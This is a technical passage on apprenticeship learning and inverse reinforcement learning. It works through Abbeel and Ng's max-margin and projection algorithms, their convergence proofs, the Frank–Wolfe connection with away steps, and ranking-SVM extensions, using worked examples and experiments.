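The reward weights change a lot between rounds, although the demonstration stays the same. The round 1 weights reward B and C equally, while the round 2 weights reward only C. Under the round 2 weights the expert isn't optimal, since always-C scores 1 and the expert scores ½. If the planner had broken the tie towards C, the round 2 weights would have been (1, 0), which reward only B. The weights in the middle of a run mainly show what the policies found so far lack compared with the expert.

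A, B and C are all the same distance from the expert at (0.5, 0.5), about 0.707, so the individual policies don't get closer to it either. The set of policies does improve, because a mixture of B and C matches the expert, while no mixture of A and B does.

### Why the algorithm returns a set of policies

When the loop stops, t is at most ε. Since t is the largest margin that any weights can achieve, for every weight vector of length at most 1, the expert is at most ε ahead of at least one found policy. This includes the true weights, so under the expert's true reward, one of the found policies is nearly as good as the expert or better. Which policy that is depends on the true weights, which are unknown. In the example, always-B does at least as well as the expert if w₁ ≥ w₂, and always-C does if w₂ ≥ w₁. Abbeel and Ng therefore return the whole set and suggest two ways to finish.

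One option is for the designer to watch the policies and pick one that performs acceptably, using human judgement in place of the missing reward. The designer need not watch all of them, because some subset of k + 1 policies has the same guarantee, where k is the number of features. With fifteen features, that is sixteen policies, about half the number that 30 rounds produce.

The other is to find the best mixture with a second quadratic program:

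minimise ‖μE − μ‖₂

subject to μ = Σⱼ λⱼμ(j), λⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ λⱼ = 1.

The unknowns are now the probabilities λⱼ, and the solution is the mixture of found policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. In the example, this mixture gives A probability 0 and B and C probability ½ each, which matches μE exactly. In general, the closest mixture is within ε of μE, so its value is within ε of the expert's under any reward the theory allows. The same program also selects the k + 1 policies for the designer to watch.

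The mixture needs no human judge, but it matches the expert only on average. Suppose an expert driver is touching another car 6% of the time. A mixture could match this rate by using, on 6 trips out of 100, a policy that rams other cars from start to finish. A person reviewing each policy would reject the ramming one.

Some later accounts simplify the output. The textbook version by Gammelli and colleagues, for example, returns the last weights and the one policy, among those found, whose features best match the expert's. Both outputs fail in the three-policy example. All three policies match equally badly, so the algorithm might return always-B, which earns nothing if the expert cares only about C. The last weights can take any values with w₁ = w₂ ≥ 0, including zero.

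Gammelli and colleagues warn that an expert who isn't optimal may lead to the trivial answer w = 0 and t = 0. For example, suppose the expert spends 40% of the time on A and 30% each on B and C, so that μE = (0.3, 0.3). The loop finds A, B and C as before, but in round 3 only zero weights give a margin of zero, because no other weights make this expert optimal. The second quadratic program still works, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An answer of zero therefore means that the search has found no reward that explains the expert, though it may still have found a way to do as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng wanted to do as well as the expert, and they say that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true reward.

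### The gridworld test

In their first experiments, Abbeel and Ng measured how many demonstrations the algorithm needs. They divided a grid of 128 × 128 cells into 64 macrocells of 16 × 16 cells, and gave each macrocell a feature that is 1 inside it and 0 outside. The agent starts in a random cell and can try to move in four directions, but 30% of the time it makes a random move instead. The discount factor is 0.99. To create a true reward, they gave each macrocell a weight of zero with probability 0.9 and a random weight between 0 and 1 otherwise, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. A typical grid therefore has about six rewarded macrocells. The expert follows the optimal policy.

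They compared the algorithm with three simpler ways of imitating the expert:

- "Mimic the expert" copies the expert's action in any cell where the demonstrations include one, and acts at random elsewhere.
- The stochastic macrocell policy chooses each action as often as the expert chose it in that macrocell.
- The majority-vote policy always takes the expert's most common action in that macrocell.

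The number of demonstrated trajectories ranged from one to 100,000, with results averaged over 20 grids. The inverse reinforcement learning algorithm came close to the expert's performance with only a few trajectories, while the others needed far more. The two macrocell policies never reached that level, because an optimal agent often needs different actions in different parts of a macrocell. They beat mimicry when data were scarce, because they specified actions even for cells the expert had never visited. When Abbeel and Ng specified which macrocells had rewards, but not how large the rewards were, the algorithm needed even fewer trajectories.

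They explain that a reward describes the task compactly. The algorithm has to learn only 64 weights, whereas mimicry has to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells. The result is also much better than their theory guarantees. For 64 features, a rescaled tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their bound requires about 100,000 trajectories.

However, the comparison favors the algorithm in some ways. It had the exact transition probabilities and an exact solver, which none of the three baselines used, so part of its advantage comes from knowing how the grid works. The true reward was also an exact weighted sum of the features. The algorithm's score was that of the best policy in its returned set under the true reward, which is equivalent to having a perfect judge choose the policy. A fairer test would have scored the mixture, which needs no judge, or given the baselines a planner too.

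*Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a smaller version of this design, with 16 × 16 cells divided into 64 macrostates of 2 × 2 cells. All but three of the macrostates have negative rewards. Each feature covers only four cells instead of 256, so a reward on this grid is a much less compact description than on the original.

### Five driving styles

The second set of experiments used a simulated highway. The car drives at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Because it can't brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. One author drove in each of five styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples per style. Planning used a simplified version of the simulator with a finite number of states.

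The "nice" style gives priority to avoiding collisions, then prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" style hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" stays in the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars, while "right lane nasty" drives off the road and comes back to hit them. "Middle lane" stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars. The table gives the main feature expectations, with the demonstration first and the learned policy second.

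| Style | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 |
| Nasty | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Right lane nice | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 |
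| Middle lane | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Every number for the demonstrations is a multiple of 1/1,200, up to rounding, so Abbeel and Ng seem to have computed these shares of driving time without discounting. For instance, the nasty driver was in collision for 140 of the 1,200 samples, or 14 seconds out of two minutes.

Over the six features that Abbeel and Ng published (the four above, the left lane and off-road left), the distance between the learned policy and the demonstrations is about 0.05 or less for every style except nasty, where it is 0.19. The nasty policy spends much less time in the middle lane than the driver did. But it also hits more cars, which was the aim of that style, so it arguably does better by the driver's own standard. A large feature distance isn't always a failure, since some features may not matter to the expert.

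The weights are harder to interpret. Abbeel and Ng published those that produced each learned policy and said they "generally make intuitive sense", but noted that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The weights for the nice style do seem to make sense: −0.077 for collisions, 0.032 for the right lane, 0.008 for the middle and left lanes, and negative values for leaving the road. The middle lane's weight is only 0.0001 higher than the left lane's, although the driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane.

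The right-lane-nasty weights fit less well. They are 0.108 for collisions, 0.059 for the right lane and 0.056 for off-road right. Under these weights alone, a car should never leave the right lane, because it gets more reward there and can also collide with other cars. Yet the learned policy spends 73% of its time off the road. The nine other distance features, whose weights the paper omits, presumably explain this. The weights also come from whichever round produced the chosen policy, and as the three-policy example shows, the weights from a single round can be a poor guide to what the expert values.

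Abbeel and Ng judged the results of this experiment by eye. They looked through the policies from 30 rounds, picked one for each style, and decided that it "qualitatively" matched the demonstration and that its weights were sensible. They report no test in which people who didn't know the intended style had to identify it from the videos. The feature expectations are the only numerical evidence, and they describe policies that Abbeel and Ng had already selected.

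The choice of features probably helped too, since nearly all fifteen were related to the five styles. Abbeel and Ng left open the problem of how to construct and select features automatically.

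## Why maximising the margin matches feature expectations

In every round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a reward, but its guarantee concerns feature expectations. The link between the two is that the margin is a distance. For any list of found policies,

max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of [ minⱼ w · (μE − μ(j)) ] = min over μ in M of ‖μE − μ‖₂,

where M is the convex hull of the found μ(j), which contains exactly the feature expectations that mixtures of the found policies can reach. The left side is the largest margin t. The right side is the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture.

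### Proof of the identity

1. Replace the list by its hull. For fixed w, the lead w · (μE − μ) is linear in μ, so its minimum over M occurs at a corner, and every corner is a found policy. The minimum over the list therefore equals the minimum over M.
2. Swap the max and the min. Von Neumann's minimax theorem allows this because both sets are convex, closed and bounded, and the lead is linear in w and in μ separately.
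3. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For fixed μ, the lead is at most ‖w‖₂ ‖μE − μ‖₂, which is at most ‖μE − μ‖₂. The unit vector pointing from μ to μE achieves this, so the inner maximum is the distance from μ to μE.

The swap is the only step that isn't routine, and it has a geometric justification. Let μ̄ be the point of M nearest to μE, and let w be the unit vector pointing from μ̄ to μE. The hyperplane through μ̄ perpendicular to w has no found policy on the expert's side, because moving slightly from μ̄ towards such a policy would reach a point of M closer to μE. So under w, every found policy scores lower than the expert by at least ‖μE − μ̄‖₂. No other weights give a larger margin, because the expert's lead over the mixture μ̄ is at most this distance, and some policy in the mixture always scores at least as much as the mixture does.

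In round 2 of the worked run, the policies found were A and B, so M is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Its nearest point to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0). The distance between these two points is 0.5, which is the margin that the quadratic program returned, and the direction from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) is (0, 1), which matches the weights it returned.

### Two sides of one problem

SVM researchers have long used the same fact. *A Primal-Dual Framework for Symmetric Cone Programming* (2024) treats finding the widest margin between two sets of points and finding the shortest distance between their hulls as a primal–dual pair, meaning two optimisation problems with the same optimal value. In IRL, one of the two hulls is the single point μE. Zahavy and colleagues (2020) use "inverse reinforcement learning" for the problem of choosing weights and "apprenticeship learning" for the problem of choosing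 a mixture.

A solution to either problem gives a solution to the other while t is positive. The nearest mixture gives the weights, which point from it to μE. To go the other way, take the unit-margin program for v. Solvers usually return a multiplier αⱼ ≥ 0 for each constraint along with the solution, and these satisfy

v = Σⱼ αⱼ (μE − μ(j)).

Dividing the multipliers by their sum gives the probabilities λⱼ of the closest mixture. In round 2, both multipliers are 2, so v = (0, 2) and the mixture is half A and half B. Abbeel and Ng's second quadratic program, which finds the closest mixture, is therefore the dual of the first. It has to be solved separately only when the margin reaches zero, where the unit-margin program has no solution.

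The identity also helps check approximate solvers. Any weights of length 1 give a smallest lead of at most t, and any mixture gives a distance of at least t, so if the two numbers are close, both answers are nearly optimal.

The margin is zero exactly when some mixture of the found policies matches μE. An expert's true μE always lies in the feature-expectation polytope, so the margin would be zero from the start if the list of found policies contained every policy. It is positive during a run only because the list is incomplete. When the margin reaches zero, the nearest mixture equals μE, so the difference between them no longer gives a direction for the weights. The demonstrations can leave more than one weight vector possible.

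Even good final weights don't replace the mixture, because a planner given equal rewards for B and C may return a policy that always chooses B. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*: for some convex objectives, no single reward has exactly the desired policies as its optimal policies. Matching the expert's feature expectations as closely as possible may require randomising, but an ordinary reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.

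The search also works without an expert. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, build a set of policies from which one can pick the best for any given reward. Their program is Abbeel and Ng's with the origin in place of μE, so the worst-case value of the set is minus the distance from the origin to its hull. If exactly one of d features is on at each step, the rescaled feature expectations are non-negative and sum to 1. The nearest such point to the origin has every entry equal to 1/d and is 1/√d away, so no set of policies can have a worst-case value above −1/√d. Zahavy and colleagues also prove that the worst-case value strictly improves in each round until the search stops, even if one deletes the policies that aren't on the edge of the margin.

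### Other limits on the weights

Only step 3 of the proof uses the length of w. A different limit on the weights gives a different measure of distance, which Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues describe using dual norms. The dual norm of a vector d is the largest value of w · d over all weights w whose norm is at most 1. The last column below shows the margin in round 1 of the example, when the gap between the expert and always-A is (0.5, 0.5).

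| Allowed weights | What the mixture minimises | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at most 1 | Straight-line distance | 0.707 |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 (the L1 ball) | Largest gap in any one feature | 0.5 |
| Each between −1 and 1 (a box) | Sum of the gaps in all features | 1 |
| Non-negative and sum to 1 (the simplex) | Largest shortfall in any one feature | 0.5 |

The simplex differs from the other weight sets because it is one-sided. If more of every feature is good, a policy should not be penalised for exceeding the expert on a feature, so the quantity to minimise is maxᵢ (μE,ᵢ − μᵢ), which can be negative. For example, the expert who wastes 40% of the time on A has μE = (0.3, 0.3). Feature matching reproduces this waste, but the simplex version picks B and C half the time each, which beats the expert by 0.2 on both features and therefore under every allowed reward. Syed and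 Schapire's game uses this set of weights.

Choosing the best set in practice depends partly on experiment. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) compares two sets, a convex hull of known costs and a box, on an inventory problem whose true cost combines ordering, holding and sales. The problem suits the hull, and the hull's weights settled faster. The two performed similarly with few states, but the box did better as the number of states grew.

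### What a distance of ε costs

If the search ends with a mixture whose feature expectations are within ε of μE, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that its value differs from the expert's by at most ε times the length of the true weight vector w*. If the absolute values of the entries of w* sum to at most 1, its length is also at most 1, so the values differ by at most ε.

The bound works in both directions, so the mixture can't be more than ε better than the expert either, and matching copies a bad driver as closely as a good one.

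For weights of length 1, the bound is exact because the loss equals ε when the true reward weights point from the mixture's feature expectations to the expert's. The margin in each round is therefore the largest loss that the best mixture so far could have under any such reward. Under Abbeel and Ng's assumption about w*, the bound is often too pessimistic, because the worst possible loss is only the largest gap in any one feature. With 64 features and a gap of 0.01 in each, the straight-line distance is 0.08 but the loss is at most 0.01. An algorithm that waits for the distance to reach 0.01 therefore runs longer than it must to guarantee a loss of at most 0.01.

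### When the reward is not linear

Real rewards are rarely exact weighted sums of somebody's chosen features. Let

R*(s) = w* · φ(s) + e(s),

where the error e(s) is never larger than η in absolute value. Over a whole trajectory the errors add up to at most η/(1−γ) in either direction, so they can change the difference between two policies' values by at most 2η/(1−γ). The mixture is then worse than the expert by at most

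ε + 2η/(1−γ).

Abbeel and Ng call this "graceful degradation" and write the extra loss as proportional to η. They leave out the constant, which is 200 when γ = 0.99. However, values also grow with 1/(1−γ), and multiplying the extra loss by 1−γ gives an extra loss per step of at most 2η.

More rounds or more demonstrations do not reduce this term. Suppose the expert chooses between B and C once, at the start, while the learner chooses at every step, and their feature expectations match perfectly. If the state records the last action and the true reward subtracts 0.2 for every switch, the learner loses about 0.1 per step. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.4, so it isn't tight here, but the algorithm cannot detect the loss.

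### The projection method

Since the margin is a distance, an algorithm can work on the distance directly and skip the quadratic program. Abbeel and Ng's projection method does this by keeping a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of its current mixture. It starts with μ̄ = μ(0) and repeats:

1. Set w = μE − μ̄ and t = ‖μE − μ̄‖₂. Stop if t ≤ ε.
2. Find the best policy for the reward w · φ and compute its feature expectations μ′.
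3. Move μ̄ to the point nearest μE on the line through μ̄ and μ′.

The new point is μ̄ + α(μ′ − μ̄), where

α = (μ′ − μ̄) · (μE − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖₂².

If μE lies in the polytope, α is always between 0 and 1, so the new point is again a mixture. It gives the new policy probability α and multiplies all the old probabilities by 1 − α. With an estimated μE, α can exceed 1, and Zahavy and colleagues point out that one then has to cap it at 1.

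On the three-policy example with μE = (0.5, 0.5), the run begins as follows.

| Round | Current point μ̄ | Distance t | Best policy for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.707 | B, tied with C |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | C |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.224 | B |
| 4 | (0.408, 0.338) | 0.186 | C |
| 5 | (0.361, 0.414) | 0.163 | B |

The projection method's first two rounds are the same as those of the max-margin version, which finishes in round 3 with a distance of zero. The projection method then steps towards B and C in turn, and its distance falls below 0.1 in round 13 and below 0.01 after about 1,250 rounds. It is slow because it started from policy A, which is useless for matching this expert, and each round can only shrink A's probability by the factor 1 − α. That probability is 0.3 in round 3, 0.25 in round 4 and 0.22 in round 5. The quadratic program recomputes all the probabilities, so it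 sets A's to zero immediately.

Abbeel and Ng did not find the same pattern in a larger problem, a 128 × 128 gridworld. With μE known exactly and results averaged over 40 runs, the two versions converged at similar rates over 30 rounds, and the projection method did slightly better. This doesn't contradict the theory. Given the same starting point and the same new policy, the quadratic program always gets at least as close to the expert as the projection method does, but the two versions soon have different weights and so find different policies. The test may also have been too short for the quadratic program's ability to reach an exact match to make much difference. With 64 features, an exact match can require 65 policies, and 30 rounds find at most about half that many.

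### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Theorem 1 in Abbeel and Ng says that both versions reach t ≤ ε after at most

O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(·) hides a constant factor. The number of states doesn't appear, although each round still has to solve an MDP.

The proof follows one projection step. Put the origin at μ̄ and let r be the distance to μE. The new policy is optimal for the reward pointing towards μE, so it lies at least as far in that direction as the expert does, at some h ≥ r. Let p be its sideways distance from the line through μ̄ and μE. By similar triangles, the step multiplies r by

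p/√(p² + h²) ≤ D/√(D² + r²),

where D bounds the distance between any two points of the polytope. Each of the k entries lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so D = √k/(1−γ). (The lemma in the conference paper prints k here in place of √k, but the later steps use √k.) As long as r is above ε, each round therefore multiplies it by at most D/√(D² + ε²), and counting how many such factors take D down to ε gives the theorem. The max-margin version does at least as well in each round because its mixture is the nearest of all those available, including the projected point.

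For fifteen features and a rescaled tolerance of 0.1, as in the driving example, this count comes to about 11,000 rounds. Much of that is slack in the proof. Abbeel and Ng apply the slowest factor, the one for r = ε, to every round, though larger distances shrink faster. Squaring the inequality and taking reciprocals gives

1/r_new² ≥ 1/r² + 1/D²,

so 1/r² grows by at least 1/D² per round, and D²/ε² = k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds are enough. The logarithm is gone and the count falls to 1,500. The three-policy example shows how much further reality can be from the worst case: there, 1/r² grows by about 8 per round, while the bound promises only 0.5.

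The argument requires μE to be in the polytope. For a noisy estimate, Abbeel and Ng prove convergence, in the longer version of their paper, to a small ball that surrounds the estimate and touches the polytope.

Theorem 2 gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ), which is far more than the driving experiment used. The proof allots half of the tolerance ε to estimating μE and half to the search. After rescaling by 1−γ, each entry of a trajectory's feature sum lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expectation, the mean of an entry over m trajectories is off by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). Summing over the k entries, the probability that any of them is off by more than τ is at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m). The whole vector is within ε/2 if every rescaled entry is within τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k). Substituting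 this τ and requiring the failure probability to be at most δ gives the bound on m.

The factor k in the number of demonstrations comes entirely from using Euclidean distance. Under Abbeel and Ng's assumption about the true weights, only the largest gap in any single feature needs to be small. Then τ can be (1−γ)ε/2, and the bound loses its factor of k. For fifteen features, a rescaled tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound falls from about 19,000 trajectories to about 1,300.

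### The Frank–Wolfe method and away steps

Sixteen years after the projection method appeared, Zahavy and colleagues showed that it is a special case of an algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. The Frank–Wolfe method minimises a smooth convex function h over a convex set. At each step it finds the point of the set that lies furthest in the direction in which h falls fastest, and moves part of the way there. For feature matching,

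h(μ) = ½‖μ − μE‖₂²,

whose direction of steepest descent at μ̄ is μE − μ̄. The furthest point of the polytope in that direction is the feature expectations of the best policy for the reward w = μE − μ̄, so the planner does the work of finding it. The best step length along the line is the α of the projection method.

Zahavy and colleagues remark that "projection method" is an unfortunate name, because Frank–Wolfe is popular for avoiding projections onto the whole set. Here, a direct projection would require listing every deterministic policy. The method is also known in geometry, where *Spherical Triangle Algorithm* (2018) notes that Gilbert's algorithm for the distance between polytopes coincides with Frank–Wolfe.

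The connection lets us apply sixty years of convergence results. When μE is in the polytope, the standard theorem gives h ≤ 2D²/(t+1) after t rounds. This removes the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 and gives a bound of about 6,000 rounds in the fifteen-feature case.

It also explains the zigzag. *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants* (Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi, 2015) describes how the method bounces between the corners of a face when the solution lies on that face, and reports older results showing that the 1/t rate is then close to the best it can do. If the solution is in the interior, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round (a linear rate). An expert who is optimal for some nonzero reward usually sits on the boundary, as does the expert who divides time between B and C. So the plain method can be slower at matching an optimal expert than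 at matching one who wastes some time on A.

Wolfe's remedy was the away step. In each round, the algorithm compares two moves and takes the one along which h falls faster:

- A Frank–Wolfe step moves towards the best policy for w, as before.
- An away step takes probability from the policy in the current mixture that scores worst under w and shares it among the others in proportion to their probabilities. If this brings the policy's probability to zero, the algorithm drops it.

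In the example, the two moves tie in round 3, at (0.3, 0.4). Choosing the away step lowers A's probability from 0.3 to 0.02 and the distance from 0.224 to 0.1. The next two distances are 0.012 and 0.0002. The plain method takes about 1,250 rounds to reach a distance of 0.01, while the version with away steps takes six.

Zahavy and colleagues prove a linear rate for this version:

h after t rounds ≤ h at the start · exp(−ρt), with ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(8k).

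The constant C is the facial distance of the polytope, which is the smallest distance between any face and the hull of the corners not on that face. In the triangle, the smallest distance is between A and the edge from B to C, so C = 0.707 and ρ is about 0.03. This value of ρ guarantees a distance of 0.01 within about 270 rounds.

The usefulness of the rate depends on C, and nobody knows how to bound C from the transition probabilities and features of an MDP. Zahavy and colleagues leave this as an open problem. For tolerances like those above, the bound with away steps is better than the plain one only if C is more than roughly four times ε. C can easily be small when the polytope has very many corners, because some of its faces may nearly touch. *Guarded Block Transfers for Polytope Distance* (2026), which proves a linear rate with explicit constants for the distance problem behind SVM training,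 notes that the closely related pyramidal width depends on the list of points and not only on their hull. The same is true of C. For example, if there is one feature and the policies have 2ᵐ evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, listing all of them gives C = 1/(2ᵐ − 1), while listing only the two ends gives C = 1.

The original max-margin algorithm also has a linear convergence rate. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues identify it with fully corrective Frank–Wolfe, which re-optimises in every round over all the points found so far, and Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi had already proved a linear rate for that variant. The 2020 paper calls its away-step version the first apprenticeship learning algorithm with a linear rate, but Abbeel and Ng seem to have had one in 2004 without knowing it. The 2021 paper wrongly says that Abbeel and Ng observed faster convergence for the max-margin version, when their gridworld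 showed a slight advantage for the projection version.

For the away steps there is some experimental evidence. Zahavy and colleagues ran the plain method and the away-step version ten times each in two simulations:

- A 5 × 5 gridworld with one positive reward, for 100 rounds. Each round trained a policy with 300 steps of Q-learning (a standard method that learns by trial and error) and estimated its feature expectations from 300 trajectories of 50 steps.
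- A three-lane highway with one other car and features for speed, collisions and driving off the road, for 50 rounds. Each round used 1,000 steps of Q-learning and 1,000 trajectories of 40 steps.

In both simulations, away steps brought the learner's feature expectations clearly closer to the expert's. Neither simulation satisfied the theorem's assumptions, since 300 steps of Q-learning amount to about three updates for each of the grid's 100 state–action pairs. Zahavy and colleagues say that the advantage of away steps grew as they used more computation for planning and estimation, as one would expect if errors in planning and estimation were hiding part of it. They didn't include the max-margin version, so we can't tell from these experiments whether away steps are better than the quadratic program they would replace.

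## Ranking SVM: learning a reward from ordered behaviour

The max-margin search ranks the expert above the policies that the planner has found, but it does not compare those policies with each other. A ranking SVM can use both kinds of comparison. It learns from the difference between the two items in each pair, so that the preferred item gets the higher score.

### The program and its missing bias

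Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer presented the method in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999) and in a book chapter, *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression* (2000). In one test, they sorted medical documents into relevant, partially relevant and irrelevant ones. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, applied the same idea to web search. If someone reads results from the top and clicks on 1, 3 and 7, they must have passed over result 2 before clicking on 3, so they probably prefer 3 to 2. By the same reasoning, they probably prefer 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. The clicks don't show that the three pages are good, because a better one may be on a page of results that the person never opened.

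Let xᵢ be the feature vector of item i. For all pairs in which i is preferred to j, the ranking SVM solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + c Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w · (xᵢ − xⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Each ξᵢⱼ is a slack variable that allows a penalised violation of its constraint, and c is the weight on the penalty. Most papers write this weight as C, but here C is the name of an action. Removing the slack variables gives the hard-margin form, in which every pair must satisfy its constraint.

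Ideally, one would minimise the number of pairs in the wrong order, but Joachims notes that this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Total slack is a workable substitute because minimising it is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Each pair in the wrong order needs a slack of at least 1, so the total slack is never less than the number of such pairs.

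An ordinary SVM also has a threshold b, often called the bias. Here b would cancel, because (w · xᵢ + b) − (w · xⱼ + b) = w · (xᵢ − xⱼ), so comparisons cannot determine it. Herbrich and colleagues need thresholds to turn scores back into ranks, so they set them afterwards, halfway between the closest items of neighbouring ranks.

A reward needs no such thresholds, because adding a constant to it does not change the ranking, except in tasks where episodes can end early. In those tasks, a constant reward per step favours longer episodes. A designer can capture this effect by adding a feature that always equals 1.

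### The max-margin search as a special case

Now let the items be feature expectations, and let the only pairs be "expert above found policy". The hard-margin form becomes

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w · (μE − μ(j)) ≥ 1 for every found policy j.

This is the unit-margin program of the max-margin search, so w has the same direction as the weights in that search and length 1/t. In round 2 of the worked run, for example, w was (0, 2) and t was ½.

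Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also write the ranking SVM in terms of feature expectations. They describe demonstrations as implicit preferences, since IRL treats the demonstrated behaviour as better than all other behaviour. On this view, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm runs a ranking SVM in every round, with preferences that come from assuming the expert is best rather than from a judge.

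Slack allows a solution in cases where the hard-margin form has none. In round 3 of the worked run, the expert splits time equally between B and C, and no weights give the expert a higher value than all three of A, B and C. With any slack penalty of at least 2, the solution is (1, 1). These weights give B and C equal value, so the expert is optimal. The comparisons with B and C each use a slack of 1.

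Slack also limits how much any one comparison can affect the weights. The solution is still a sum of differences,

w = Σⱼ αⱼ (μE − μ(j)),

but no multiplier αⱼ can now exceed c. Dividing the multipliers by their sum used to give the probabilities of the mixture nearest to the expert. With slack, it gives the nearest mixture in which no policy has more than a certain share. This protects the weights against a single badly measured policy. However, 1/‖w‖ is no longer the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture, so Abbeel and Ng's stopping rule can't rely on it.

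### What the lower ranks reveal

In the three-policy example, where A, B and C score 0, w₁ and w₂, suppose we know only that C ranks above A and B. The constraints are w₂ ≥ 1 and w₂ − w₁ ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies them is (0, 1). If we also know that B ranks above A, then w₁ ≥ 1 as well, and the solution is (1, 2).

| Known order | Weights w | Scores of A, B, C | Margin 1/‖w‖ |
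|---|---|---|---|
| C above A and B | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| C above B above A | (1, 2) | 0, 1, 2 | 0.447 |

The extra comparison shows that feature 1 adds to the reward. We could not learn this from an expert who always picks C, however long we watched. This matters when C is unavailable, because a planner with weights (0, 1) has no reason to choose B over A. The margin in the second row is less than half as wide, even though the reward was learned from more information, so a wide margin doesn't mean we know the reward well.

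The order determines the sign of w₁ but not its size. Any weights with w₂ > w₁ > 0, such as (1, 1.1) and (1, 10), produce the order C, B, A. The ratio of 2 to 1 arises because the shortest solution makes both neighbouring gaps exactly 1.

The price of slack can also hide the lower ranks. For prices between 1 and 3, the solution for the full order is

w = ((c − 1)/2, (c + 1)/2).

At c = 3 this is (1, 2), as in the hard-margin form. At c = 1 it is (0, 1), the same as without the comparison of B with A, because a slack of 1 on that pair adds less to the objective than lengthening w would.

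### Ranked taxi drivers

Castro, Li and Zhang prove a general version of this point in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*. A reward can explain the expert perfectly yet give equal value to two other policies, one of which is far worse than the other under the true reward. They wrote the paper in 2011, and a conference rejected it. Castro posted it in 2019 after a researcher asked how to cite this result, and said he would not submit it for review in its current form.

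*Ranking with Large Margin Principle* (Shashua and Levin, 2002) takes ranks as input instead of pairs. Its method chooses weights of length at most 1 to maximise the total width of the empty strips between neighbouring ranks, minus a penalty for slack. The size of the optimisation program grows with the number of items, whereas the number of pairs can grow with the square of that number.

Adding up the widths has a drawback that Castro and colleagues don't discuss. With one policy per rank, the widths add up to the top policy's score minus the bottom policy's, and the policies in between only have to stay in order. In the three-policy example the total is w₂, so the solution is (0, 1), which doesn't use the information in the lower ranks. Ng and Russell's sum of action gaps has a similar weakness.

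The first test was a 16 × 16 grid in which even rows had higher rewards than odd rows, but the optimal policy didn't reveal this difference. Castro and colleagues gave their method four ranks of behaviour, from the optimal policy down to one that followed the odd rows in the wrong direction. The recovered reward favoured even rows, and the resulting policy did at least 20% better, relative to the optimum, than the one from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. This mainly shows that the extra demonstrations are useful, since Abbeel and Ng's algorithm received only the optimal demonstrations.

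The second test used GPS records from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou, China. The researchers ranked the drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger and picked ten for each of three ranks. The road network had 2,203 segments, each with two directions, and every segment and direction had its own feature. This was too many features for their computers, so they split the city into areas with at most 130 features each and solved these separately. The resulting map gave high value to bus stations and hospitals, and it picked out the airport even though the best drivers didn't spend much time there.

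These results look sensible, but Castro and colleagues report no test of whether a driver who followed the map would find passengers faster. In an area with 130 features and 30 drivers, some set of weights can almost always reproduce any order of the drivers, including a wrong one, because there are more features than drivers. This weakens their suggestion of using large slack values to identify wrongly ranked drivers, although they say that removing such drivers greatly improved a related system for choosing routes.

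### Preference-Based Policy Learning

A ranking needn't be complete before learning starts. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, build one up as the robot learns. They had swarms of small robots in mind. Simulating a swarm is slow and inaccurate, and a person can hardly demonstrate what one robot in it should do. But a person can watch two attempts and say which is better. Their method, PPL, repeats four steps:

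1. The robot carries out a new policy.
2. The expert places this policy in the ranking of all earlier ones.
3. A ranking SVM with a slack price of 1 fits weights to every pair in the ranking.
4. An evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps the best result, looks for a policy that scores well under these weights and differs from the earlier ones. The robot runs the candidates by itself, without the expert.

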